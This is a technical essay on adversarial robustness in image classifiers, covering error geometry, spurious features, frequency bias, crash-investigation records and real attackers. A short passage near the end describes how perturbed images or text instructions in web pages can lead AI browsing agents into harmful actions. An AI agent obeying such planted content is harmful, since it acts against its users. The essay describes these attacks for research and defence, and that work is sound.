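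*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) supports the view that varied data matters. Its method fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed web images and their captions instead of ImageNet classes. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, it reached an average robust accuracy of 35.61% across datasets and attacks, higher than TeCoA and its later variants, which used slightly more training data. It also had the best clean accuracy among the methods that use labels or captions, though FARE's was higher.

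There is little evidence of how these newer defences perform on ImageNet-A, because researchers often test them on other datasets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses 15 datasets, including ImageNet, flowers, cars and satellite images, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses 13, including ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, but neither uses ImageNet-A. A defence could raise the average across either set of datasets while losing as much on hard photographs as TeCoA did.

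## Why robustness to small perturbations does not carry over, and how the two kinds of error are related

A classifier's error set is all the images it gets wrong. Natural adversarial examples are real photographs in that set, while a norm-bounded attacker looks for an image in the set that is close to a given photograph. A defence against one does not necessarily help with the other. For example, adversarial training pushes errors away from the training photographs but lowers accuracy on most collections of hard photographs.

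### Why a few errors imply a nearby one

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied errors on artificial data where the right answer is always known. The classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a point lay on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from random points, moving only along the sphere so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

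In many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The best way to keep errors away from other points is to gather them in a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface comes within about 0.10 of the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to the cap. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that, as a result, any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions has an average distance to the nearest error at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The limit shrinks as n grows, and their attack found no errors when n was below 100.

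Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to real images. They added random noise of standard deviation σ to every value of a photograph and measured the error rate μ, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance to the nearest error then follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary, as they do for a linear classifier with two classes. Let d be the shortest distance from the photograph to that boundary.
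2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixel values the image has.
3. A noisy copy is wrong when this number exceeds d, so μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ).
4. Solving for the distance gives d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Noise of standard deviation σ has a typical l_2 length of σ√n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so noise of length 79 has a σ of 79/388, or about 0.20. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about σΦ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.20 × 2.33 ≈ 0.47 away, which is 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A change of length 0.47 spread evenly over the image moves each value by about 0.3/255, less than a tenth of the usual 4/255 budget.

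Lowering the error rate moves the boundary only slowly. At the same noise level, one error in a million noisy copies would put the nearest error about 0.97 away, only twice as far. A 4/255 budget allows perturbations with an l_2 length of up to 6.1. Moving the boundary beyond that would put it 30 standard deviations away, and the error rate in noise would be too small to measure.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to find the nearest error they could. Most images from their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks fell close to the predicted line. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. They concluded that nearby errors are unsurprising in networks that make this many mistakes in noise.

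The formula can miss the nearest error for a particular image, because how often noise produces one wrong label doesn't determine how close the other errors are. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled an indri (a kind of lemur).

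Ford and colleagues also suggest checking defences by testing them on images with random noise, which takes little compute. Several published ImageNet defences had turned out to mask gradients without removing the errors, and none of these improved accuracy on noisy images. Their inventors could have noticed the problem with this test.

### Noisy copies and unmodified photographs

The formula assumes a flat boundary, and that assumption can fail. Madry and colleagues' defended MNIST network resisted small perturbations much better than an ordinary network, but Ford and colleagues found that it handled noise no better, which they attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

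A second result in the same paper holds for every classifier, with no assumption about the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. This bound applies to the noisy copies rather than to the photograph they came from.

To see the difference, suppose a classifier is right about every image within a distance of 79.3 of the photograph and wrong about every image further away. With the noise level above, about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that distance, so the error rate is 1%. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.3 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the photograph itself is 79.3 away. No real network behaves like this. The connection between errors in noise and perturbations of clean photographs comes from measurements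 on real networks, not from the proof.

The gap is wider for natural adversarial examples. The error rate in the formula comes from noisy versions of one photograph, whereas the errors in ImageNet-A are on different photographs, which can be very far apart in pixel values. If a classifier fails on a fifth of ordinary photographs, we can't infer from that rate how far a given photograph is from the nearest error.

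Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used handwritten digits to show that a network could become much more robust to small perturbations without making fewer mistakes on ordinary images. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of MNIST images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Digits vary mostly along a few directions, so a classifier could in principle confine its mistakes to the far end of one of them. This isn't possible on a sphere, which is the same in every direction.

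Theorists still doubt that geometry is the whole explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, considers whether results of this kind explain practical adversarial examples and concludes "likely not by itself". Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and they may occupy a small, structured part of the space.

### What training inside the budget leaves open

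Adversarial training covers only images within ε of the training photographs. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can take it outside that range, and photographing the same dragonfly against another background changes the picture far more. The training objective therefore doesn't directly constrain how the network classifies such pictures. It only requires the network to give the same answer for all images within ε of a training photograph, even where a change that small alters the true label.

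The protected regions may leave gaps even close to the data. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model the images of a class as a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. A classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and a great many directions lead off it. They prove that training in balls around the data points uses samples inefficiently, because covering the surroundings of the whole surface takes a very large number of balls. They also prove a trade-off between robustness under different norms, so a defence against one kind of small perturbation can fail against another.

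Gaps in coverage explain why adversarial training might fail to help, but not why it does harm. Explaining the harm requires a reason for the network to rely more on cues that fail in new photographs.

### Core and spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) offer such a reason in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. In their model, a linear predictor estimates a number from two groups of features. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features are only correlated with it, as water is with stingrays. Without an attacker, an ideal predictor would give the spurious features no weight.

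Let x be the list of features, θ the list of weights and y the correct answer. An attacker who can change the features by up to ε raises the prediction error from |y − θ·x| to

|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q

The norm that measures the weights depends on the attacker's norm:

- An l_1 attacker has a limit on the sum of all changes, so the best attack puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight. The damage is ε times that weight.
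- An l_2 attacker spreads the budget in proportion to the weights. The damage is ε times the l_2 length of the list of weights.
- An l_∞ attacker changes every feature by ε at once. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose one core feature and one spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. The predictor can then put all its weight on the core feature or split it between the two without losing accuracy. The table gives the extra error the attacker can cause in each case. In the last column, the spurious feature is instead three times as large as the core feature, so it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect.

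| Attacker's norm | All weight on the core feature (1 and 0) | Weight split evenly (0.5 and 0.5) | Split, with a larger spurious feature (0.5 and 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | ε | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| l_2 | ε | 0.71ε | 0.53ε |
| l_∞ | ε | ε | 0.67ε |

Using the spurious feature always reduces the damage from an l_1 or l_2 attacker, because the attacker must either divide the budget between the two features or leave one alone. An l_∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε, so splitting the weight between them helps only if the spurious feature is larger, because the same ε then disturbs it proportionally less.

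Moayeri and colleagues computed a predictor's best weights for two core features and three spurious ones that were only partly correlated with the core ones, so using the spurious features reduced its ordinary accuracy. Under l_1 and l_2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the attack budget. For l_1 it levelled off at three fifths, the fraction of features that were spurious, because equal weights work best against a strong attacker. Under l_∞ attacks, the predictor ignored the spurious features until Moayeri and colleagues scaled those features up. When they scrambled the correlations, predictors that used all five features did consistently worse than predictors limited to the core ones.

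A linear predictor with separate core and spurious features is much simpler than an image classifier. Moayeri and colleagues list as a limitation that some cues, such as colour, belong to both the object and the background. Their analysis also assumes unlimited training data.

### Tests on twenty image classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested whether real classifiers behave in the same way. They used twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the l_2 and l_∞ norms, and five budgets for each norm. They compared these with ordinary versions on five benchmarks:

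- On ObjectNet, with its varied backgrounds and viewpoints, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than the ordinary ones did.
- On RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, the researchers added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared the drops in accuracy. With l_2 training, networks became relatively less sensitive to the object as the budget grew. With l_∞ training, this happened on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M.
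- On ImageNet-9, they compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with objects on random backgrounds. Nine of the ten l_2 networks lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten l_∞ networks.
- On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes, all ten l_2 networks had a larger gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks, compared with six of the ten l_∞ networks.

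As a control, they tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur and similar corruptions to ordinary images. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was about the same for all the networks. These corruptions damage the object and its surroundings alike and leave the correlation between them intact. This supports the view that the extra loss of accuracy on ObjectNet comes from broken correlations rather than from adversarial training making networks worse at everything.

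The evidence for l_2 training is fairly strong. The largest effect on ImageNet-9 was for a ResNet-50 trained at an l_2 budget of 5, which lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were made random, against 9.7% for the ordinary version. For l_∞ training, which most ImageNet defences use, five networks out of ten is what we would expect if the training made no difference. Moayeri and colleagues predicted a weaker effect for l_∞ because the effect there depends on the scale of the spurious features. But among the Wide-ResNet-50s they tested separately, l_∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which their theory does not explain.

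The absolute gaps are also hard to compare because adversarially trained networks start from lower accuracy, so their accuracy has less room to fall. This would make the increase in reliance look smaller than it is, and may help explain why the l_∞ results are so mixed.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the reverse direction on CIFAR-10. They tinted the pictures red for half of the classes and green for the other half, with a small share of exceptions, and trained ordinary networks on them. The stronger the link between tint and class, the better the networks did under attack, provided that the test pictures had the same tints. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on clean pictures. A cue that has nothing to do with the object can thus make a network more robust to perturbations, although many researchers had argued that relying on such cues makes networks vulnerable to them.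 The network will still fail when someone photographs the object in a different light.

Moayeri and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-A, but the mechanism would be especially harmful there because many of its photographs have misleading backgrounds. It would also fit the slightly low ObjectNet scores of the adversarially trained networks in ARES-Bench. Those networks had l_∞ training, though, and the evidence for the mechanism is weakest for that kind of training, where the explanation would be most useful.

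### Coarse and fine patterns

Another explanation concerns which patterns in an image the network uses, whether they belong to the object or the background. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves alternate over a few pixels and carry fine texture and sharp edges.

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to every test image and measured the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary network classified images well when the added waves were low-frequency but failed when they were of middle or high frequency. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the middle and high frequencies and reduced it on the low ones.

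Yin, Lopes and colleagues also trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The pictures looked plain grey to people, yet the networks reached about 50% top-1 accuracy on 1,000 classes. These fine patterns therefore carry information about the class. An ordinary network that learns to use them can classify ordinary photographs better, but it also becomes vulnerable to changes that people can't see.

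Adversarial training makes fine patterns unreliable, since an attacker can rewrite them within a small budget. Coarse patterns are harder to change, because a shift of 4/255 across a whole region barely alters its brightness. The network therefore comes to rely on them more, and changes to them do more damage. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 images with severely reduced contrast, an ordinary network scored 85.7% and an adversarially trained one scored 55.3%. Fog, which also washes out large areas of an image, hurt adversarially trained networks too. But they did better than ordinary networks on images with noise or blur, which mainly disturb or remove fine detail.

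This would explain why adversarial training helps with some images and harms others. Paintings and cartoons keep the broad shapes of objects but change their texture, which would account for the gains on ImageNet-R. In a hard photograph of a stingray on a shore, the fine texture is realistic, and the misleading part is the large area of sand around the animal, which is a coarse pattern. Relying less on fine texture does not protect the network against this, and may remove a useful clue about the animal. The results are consistent with this explanation, but these experiments did not separate the frequencies in ImageNet-A photographs.

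Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the frequencies in the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Adding a training penalty shifted this sensitivity and improved accuracy on robustness tests. Adversarial training is therefore one of several ways to change which frequencies a network uses, and no single choice suits every kind of change to an image.

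### Where robust classifiers disagree with people

People classify most natural hard images correctly, so adversarial training should help with these images if it makes networks process images as people do. There is some evidence that it does. When researchers made small images that an adversarially trained network and an undefended one classified differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. Reznik and colleagues tested images that their four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers classified differently from each other.

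They built the test images in four steps:

1. They chose two of the classifiers and assigned each a different class from a list of eight, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, for a picture that the first classifier confidently labels a lion and the second a race car. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking could not affect it.
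3. They repeated this for all six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, and kept the three most disputed pictures for each combination. That gave 1,008 pictures.
4. They showed the pictures to 60 people, who chose between the two labels. Ten people judged each picture.

On the pictures designed around it, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other nine people matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people chose the same label, so the result doesn't depend on ambiguous pictures.

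The selection explains part of this. Because the two classifiers always give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches each human choice. Their average agreement with people must therefore be 50%, whatever the networks are like, and the four scores do average 50.0%. However, none of the four stood out, even though the test could have identified a network with human-like categories. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, with realistic disagreement among people, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on its own pictures.

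For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues scored each classifier on pictures designed around the other three. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Every picture is still one on which two robust networks disagree, so these figures don't estimate how often such classifiers disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

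Across the 17 classifiers, robustness, measured as accuracy under PGD, did not correlate significantly with human agreement, although only a strong correlation would be detectable among so few. Reznik and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to the same gap in the training objective that affects hard photographs.

The study has no undefended networks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries closer to or further from human ones. The pictures are also generated, and some are hard to describe. Even so, they show that a network can withstand small changes to photographs and still have category boundaries very different from people's.

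### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that this difference in categories is the cause of vulnerability to perturbations. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They compare the size of this manifold with that of the set of natural images of the class.

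To sample the collection, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that the picture shows, say, a cat. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the samples vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural pictures of a class vary in about 10. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the samples vary in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP's collections were just as large, and a description made of random letters gave no fewer directions than "a photo of a bedroom".

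Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network would accept exponentially many pictures as cats that no person would, which is why the mismatch is called "exponential misalignment". A region that extends in nearly every direction also passes close to nearly every image, so a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into the cat region. In a simplified model that represents the region as an ellipsoid in 3,072-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose.

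Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the regions had fewer dimensions and were further from random starting images. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. Samples from a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but nearly all other samples looked like noise. The same trends appeared among ImageNet networks.

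The correlation is clear, but the causal claim is less so. If small changes can fool a network, a small change is enough to make it classify random noise as a cat. The resulting samples keep nearly all the variation of the original noise, so their dimension is high. Dimension and robust accuracy may therefore both measure the network's sensitivity to small changes, rather than one causing the other.

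Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks give correctly classified test pictures only about 60% to 70% confidence. Many real photographs therefore also fall below the 90% threshold and outside their regions, so part of the drop in dimension could come from lower confidence rather than better categories.

On this account, both kinds of error could have a common cause. A network that labels a stingray on a shore as a volcano has too broad a volcano category, just as one that labels a perturbed panda as a gibbon has too broad a gibbon category. But the network also leaves the stingray out of its stingray category, and narrowing every category would not correct that. A network could shrink its stingray category towards the most typical stingrays, which would protect them from perturbations but exclude more of the unusual ones.

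## Which threat model better anticipates failures in use

A defence against small perturbations usually costs a classifier some accuracy on other photographs, so anyone who deploys one has to decide which failures to prepare for. The argument for preparing mainly for natural hard images has three premises:

- Most recorded failures involve inputs that nobody modified.
- Real attackers rarely compute gradients.
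- Robust accuracy under small perturbations does not predict how a system performs in the field.

### What crash investigators have found

Driver assistance is among the best-documented uses of computer vision because two US agencies investigate crashes of cars that have it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can seek recalls.

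In March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never a pedestrian, and whenever the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It made these errors in a scene nobody had altered. The NTSB named the inattention of the safety operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause, so the labelling error was only one of several failures.

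In March 2018, Tesla's Autopilot system steered a car out of its lane and into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and the driver's distraction.

NHTSA is now investigating how a newer Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), handles glare, dust and other airborne obscurants. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. Its software is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or warn of poor camera performance, until immediately before the impact. In each of the crashes that came to light through Tesla's responses to the agency, FSD had also lost track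 of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began updating the warning software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. On July 2, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2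 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, as ongoing.

These questions concern natural distribution shift, since they compare performance on the same kinds of object in good and bad visibility. Glare and fog do not fit either threat model exactly. If a person couldn't see the car ahead either, the image is not a natural adversarial example, because people must be able to classify those correctly. But it is much further from a norm-bounded perturbation, since fog changes large areas of a picture by far more than 4/255. Adversarial training might even make performance worse here, since Ford and colleagues found that fog hurt adversarially trained networks.

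Many crashes involve no known perception error. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation into Autopilot, it concluded that the controls and warnings were in some circumstances insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver in a fatal crash into a family's home in Texas had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, mostly at intersections, which could come from errors in perception or in how the software plans the car's route.

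Some cases remain unclear. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not independently confirmed this, according to Digital Trends.

### How much the crash record can prove

None of these findings involves a computed perturbation, which supports the premise about unmodified inputs. But the record partly reflects how few people attack cars. Suppose a system handles a billion images a year and misclassifies one in 100,000, which makes 10,000 ordinary errors. If a hundred people each attacked it once with a perturbation and all succeeded, the attacks would account for only about 1% of its failures. Attacks can therefore be rare in the record even if any attacker could fool the system.

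Crash reports also resemble ImageNet-A in how they are selected. Millions of cars drive through ordinary scenes, and investigators examine the few scenes where something went wrong. As with adversarial filtration, this gives a good idea of what failures look like but not of how often they happen. To calculate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars had driven, and its July request asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led to under-reporting.

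Investigators may also be more likely to identify fog as a cause of failure, since it is visible in the recorded video, than a faint perturbation, which would be easy to miss unless they looked for it. This possible bias is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence of hidden attacks, which would be hard to carry out against a moving camera.

### What attackers do in practice

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (Apruzzese et al., 2022) includes a case study of a commercial phishing detector that judges web pages by their appearance, since phishing pages usually imitate a known brand's login page. In the phishing pages that had caused the detector trouble, attackers had used simple tricks that need no machine learning, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

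Of the five action spaces, these phishing pages belong to the content-constrained one. A page has to convince a victim, but it may differ from the brand's real page as much as the attacker likes, so a perturbation budget is unnecessary. The study unavoidably covers only pages that somebody has recognised as phishing, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely and that no victim reported.

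For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems, and some had experienced them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they compared the six attacks that researchers study most with the way 271 practitioners use AI. Every threat model applied somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely get. Surveys miss attacks that nobody noticed, and companies may not want to admit to the others. Still, both surveys suggest that a white-box attacker knows more about the system than most real attackers would.

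Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios researchers had used to justify defences against small perturbations and asked whether a motivated attacker in each one would use such perturbations.

- **Licence plates.** A driver could perturb a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people may review the photographs, and drivers can contest a ticket in court. Simulated mud or a retractable cover would work against human reviewers as well.
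- **Cheques.** A forger could perturb a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. But if the image doesn't match the transaction, a bank teller who checks it will reverse the payment sooner, so ordinary forgery may be more attractive.
- **Face recognition.** An intruder could wear specially printed glasses to impersonate an employee. A good prosthetic disguise would fool the guard at the door too.
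- **Malware.** An attacker could make small changes to a malicious program's features. But malware authors can rewrite the code however they like, as long as the program still works, and sophisticated ones already encrypt it differently in each copy.

They describe such examples as sketches and don't claim to understand all the details of the systems, but their evidence from real attacks supports the same conclusion. Spammers build image attachments from scratch to get past filters, and pirates have hidden films inside 360-degree videos. One of the defences they praise most is a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to handle deliberately misspelled words. It didn't stop every attack, but it dealt with one that spammers were using.

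There is good evidence that real attackers rarely compute gradients, but that doesn't necessarily mean natural adversarial examples describe them better. The natural threat model in its narrow form excludes modified inputs, including a blurred logo or a misspelled word that an attacker made without any computation. Most documented attackers fall between the two models because they edit freely by hand.

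Attackers may use simple methods only because these still work. If a defender blocked blurred logos and cropped pictures, computed attacks would become relatively more attractive, especially since software now automates them. Past behaviour therefore predicts the next attack better than it predicts what attackers will do after the defence improves.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

Researchers have shown many times that computed stickers and posters can make a sign-recognition network miss a stop sign or see one that isn't there. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular commercial system. But they did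 not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, until the car has passed it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the system detect a false one. Suppose a camera records a stop sign in 20 frames, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, independently. The system will remember the sign if it recognises it even once, so the attack has to succeed in every frame, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose a poster makes the system detect a false stop sign in only 10% of frames. One frame is enough, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

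The same memory helps with natural hard images. A stop sign that the network misses at one angle will often be recognisable a moment later, so a classifier's error rate on single photographs overstates how often the car misses a sign. The memory could also make a false detection last longer, for example when the network mistakes a sign printed on a shirt for a real one.

An attack that works in the laboratory may fail on a real car, so published success rates exaggerate the danger to most drivers. But a method that works every time on one system is a serious problem for that system, even if it fails on all the others, and the crash record contained no sign of it. These sticker and poster attacks also fall outside the usual norm-bounded threat model, because the changes are visible and the attacker controls only part of the scene.

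### Whether benchmark scores predict field performance

No published study seems to compare the robust accuracy of deployed vision systems with their failure rates in use. Companies rarely disclose either figure, so the evidence for the third premise comes from benchmarks. Among non-standard ImageNet models, resistance to perturbations was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on newly collected photographs (r = −0.05).

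Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had hoped that solving the norm-bounded problem would help with others. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions directly optimised the score on that one test and did not seem to generalise to other threat models.

A collection of natural adversarial examples may not predict field performance. Scores on ImageNet-A depend heavily on the network used to filter its images, and no one has shown that models rank the same on ImageNet-A as they do in a car or a content filter. For a particular use, the most relevant test is probably a large random sample of images from that use, with separate scores for conditions such as glare. Such a test is closer to what NHTSA asked Tesla for than to either threat model.

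### Uses where small computed changes matter

Some people do have a reason to compute small changes. Artists who don't want image generators to imitate their style can process their pictures with Glaze, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023. It perturbs a picture so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. This closely matches the norm-bounded threat model, because the artist has to start from the picture they want to publish and keep the change small so that the picture still looks right to viewers.

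However, the artist has to move first. Once the picture is online, anyone training a model can try to remove the protection, and the artist can't update copies that others have already downloaded. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig and colleagues found that simple steps, such as enlarging the picture with standard software, got past several protection tools. This fits Goodfellow's judgement that the side that moves second usually wins.

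AI agents that act on images are a second case. An agent that browses the web reads images supplied by strangers, and nobody checks each one. Lukas Aichberger and colleagues showed in 2025 that computed changes to part of a screen image could lead such an agent to take harmful actions. M-Attack's success against GPT-4o shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily need the agent's weights.

Perturbing an image is useful for attacking an AI agent because the image can look normal to the user, and a wrong description of it can lead the agent to act. But an attacker may be able to write instructions as ordinary text in a web page or an image, which takes no calculation. The published work on perturbing agents' images consists mainly of demonstrations, which show that these attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

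### What accidents can't show about attackers

A determined attacker looks for the inputs that ordinary use almost never produces. In an extreme case, an experiment with two concentric spheres, attacks reliably found errors even in networks that failed on fewer than one random point in 100 million. Long use without failure would not have exposed these errors. The argument is weaker for photographs, where networks still make many ordinary errors, but it holds for any system that rarely fails.

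In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues reported finding no real system that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change. Hiding the change often helped, but an attacker who couldn't hide it could still make a more obvious change or start from a different image. The paper therefore concluded that defences against small perturbations lacked a strong security motivation, and that anyone proposing such a defence should name a real system that needs it.

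Most of them also hold that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space must be easier to attack. Goodfellow replies that the size of the error region is usually irrelevant, and that vulnerability to attack depends on how easy the errors are to find and repeat and how widely they are shared.

Natural errors can meet all three of Goodfellow's criteria, so they are also a security problem, and the criteria do not automatically favour defending against perturbations. Which kind of error is worse depends on whether the attacker can choose the image.

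Goodfellow also regards the norm-bounded game as a simplification, which narrows the disagreement. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which introduced the ALP defence, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow write that realistic attackers would probably use methods that are hard to describe with norms. They add that the paper's defences are not yet sufficient to secure a real system. The remaining dispute is about how to treat a defence that helps in one situation and does harm in another. Goodfellow proposes estimating how often each situation will arise.

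### The break-even share of attacked inputs

Goodfellow's formula for expected accuracy also gives the share of attacked inputs, q, at which a defence starts to pay. Write a for clean accuracy and r for robust accuracy, with the subscript 0 for the undefended model and 1 for the defended one. The two models have the same expected accuracy when the loss on ordinary inputs equals the gain on attacked ones:

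(1 − q)(a₀ − a₁) = q(r₁ − r₀)

Solving for q gives the break-even share:

q = (a₀ − a₁) / ((a₀ − a₁) + (r₁ − r₀))

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) trains a network to produce similar class scores for an image and its perturbed copy. Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised robust accuracy from 0.7% to 27.9% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with a clean accuracy of 72%. The defended model is the better choice only if attackers supply more than 7.1% of the inputs. This break-even share implies that the undefended network had a clean accuracy of about 74.1%, because ALP would then lose 2.1 points on clean images and gain 27.2 on attacked ones, and 2.1 / (2.1 + 27.2) is roughly 7.1%.

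The result is sensitive to that small difference in clean accuracy. Krone and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception-v3, a network of the same design, which had a clean accuracy of 77.3%. Using that figure instead raises the break-even share to 5.3 / (5.3 + 27.2), or about 16%.

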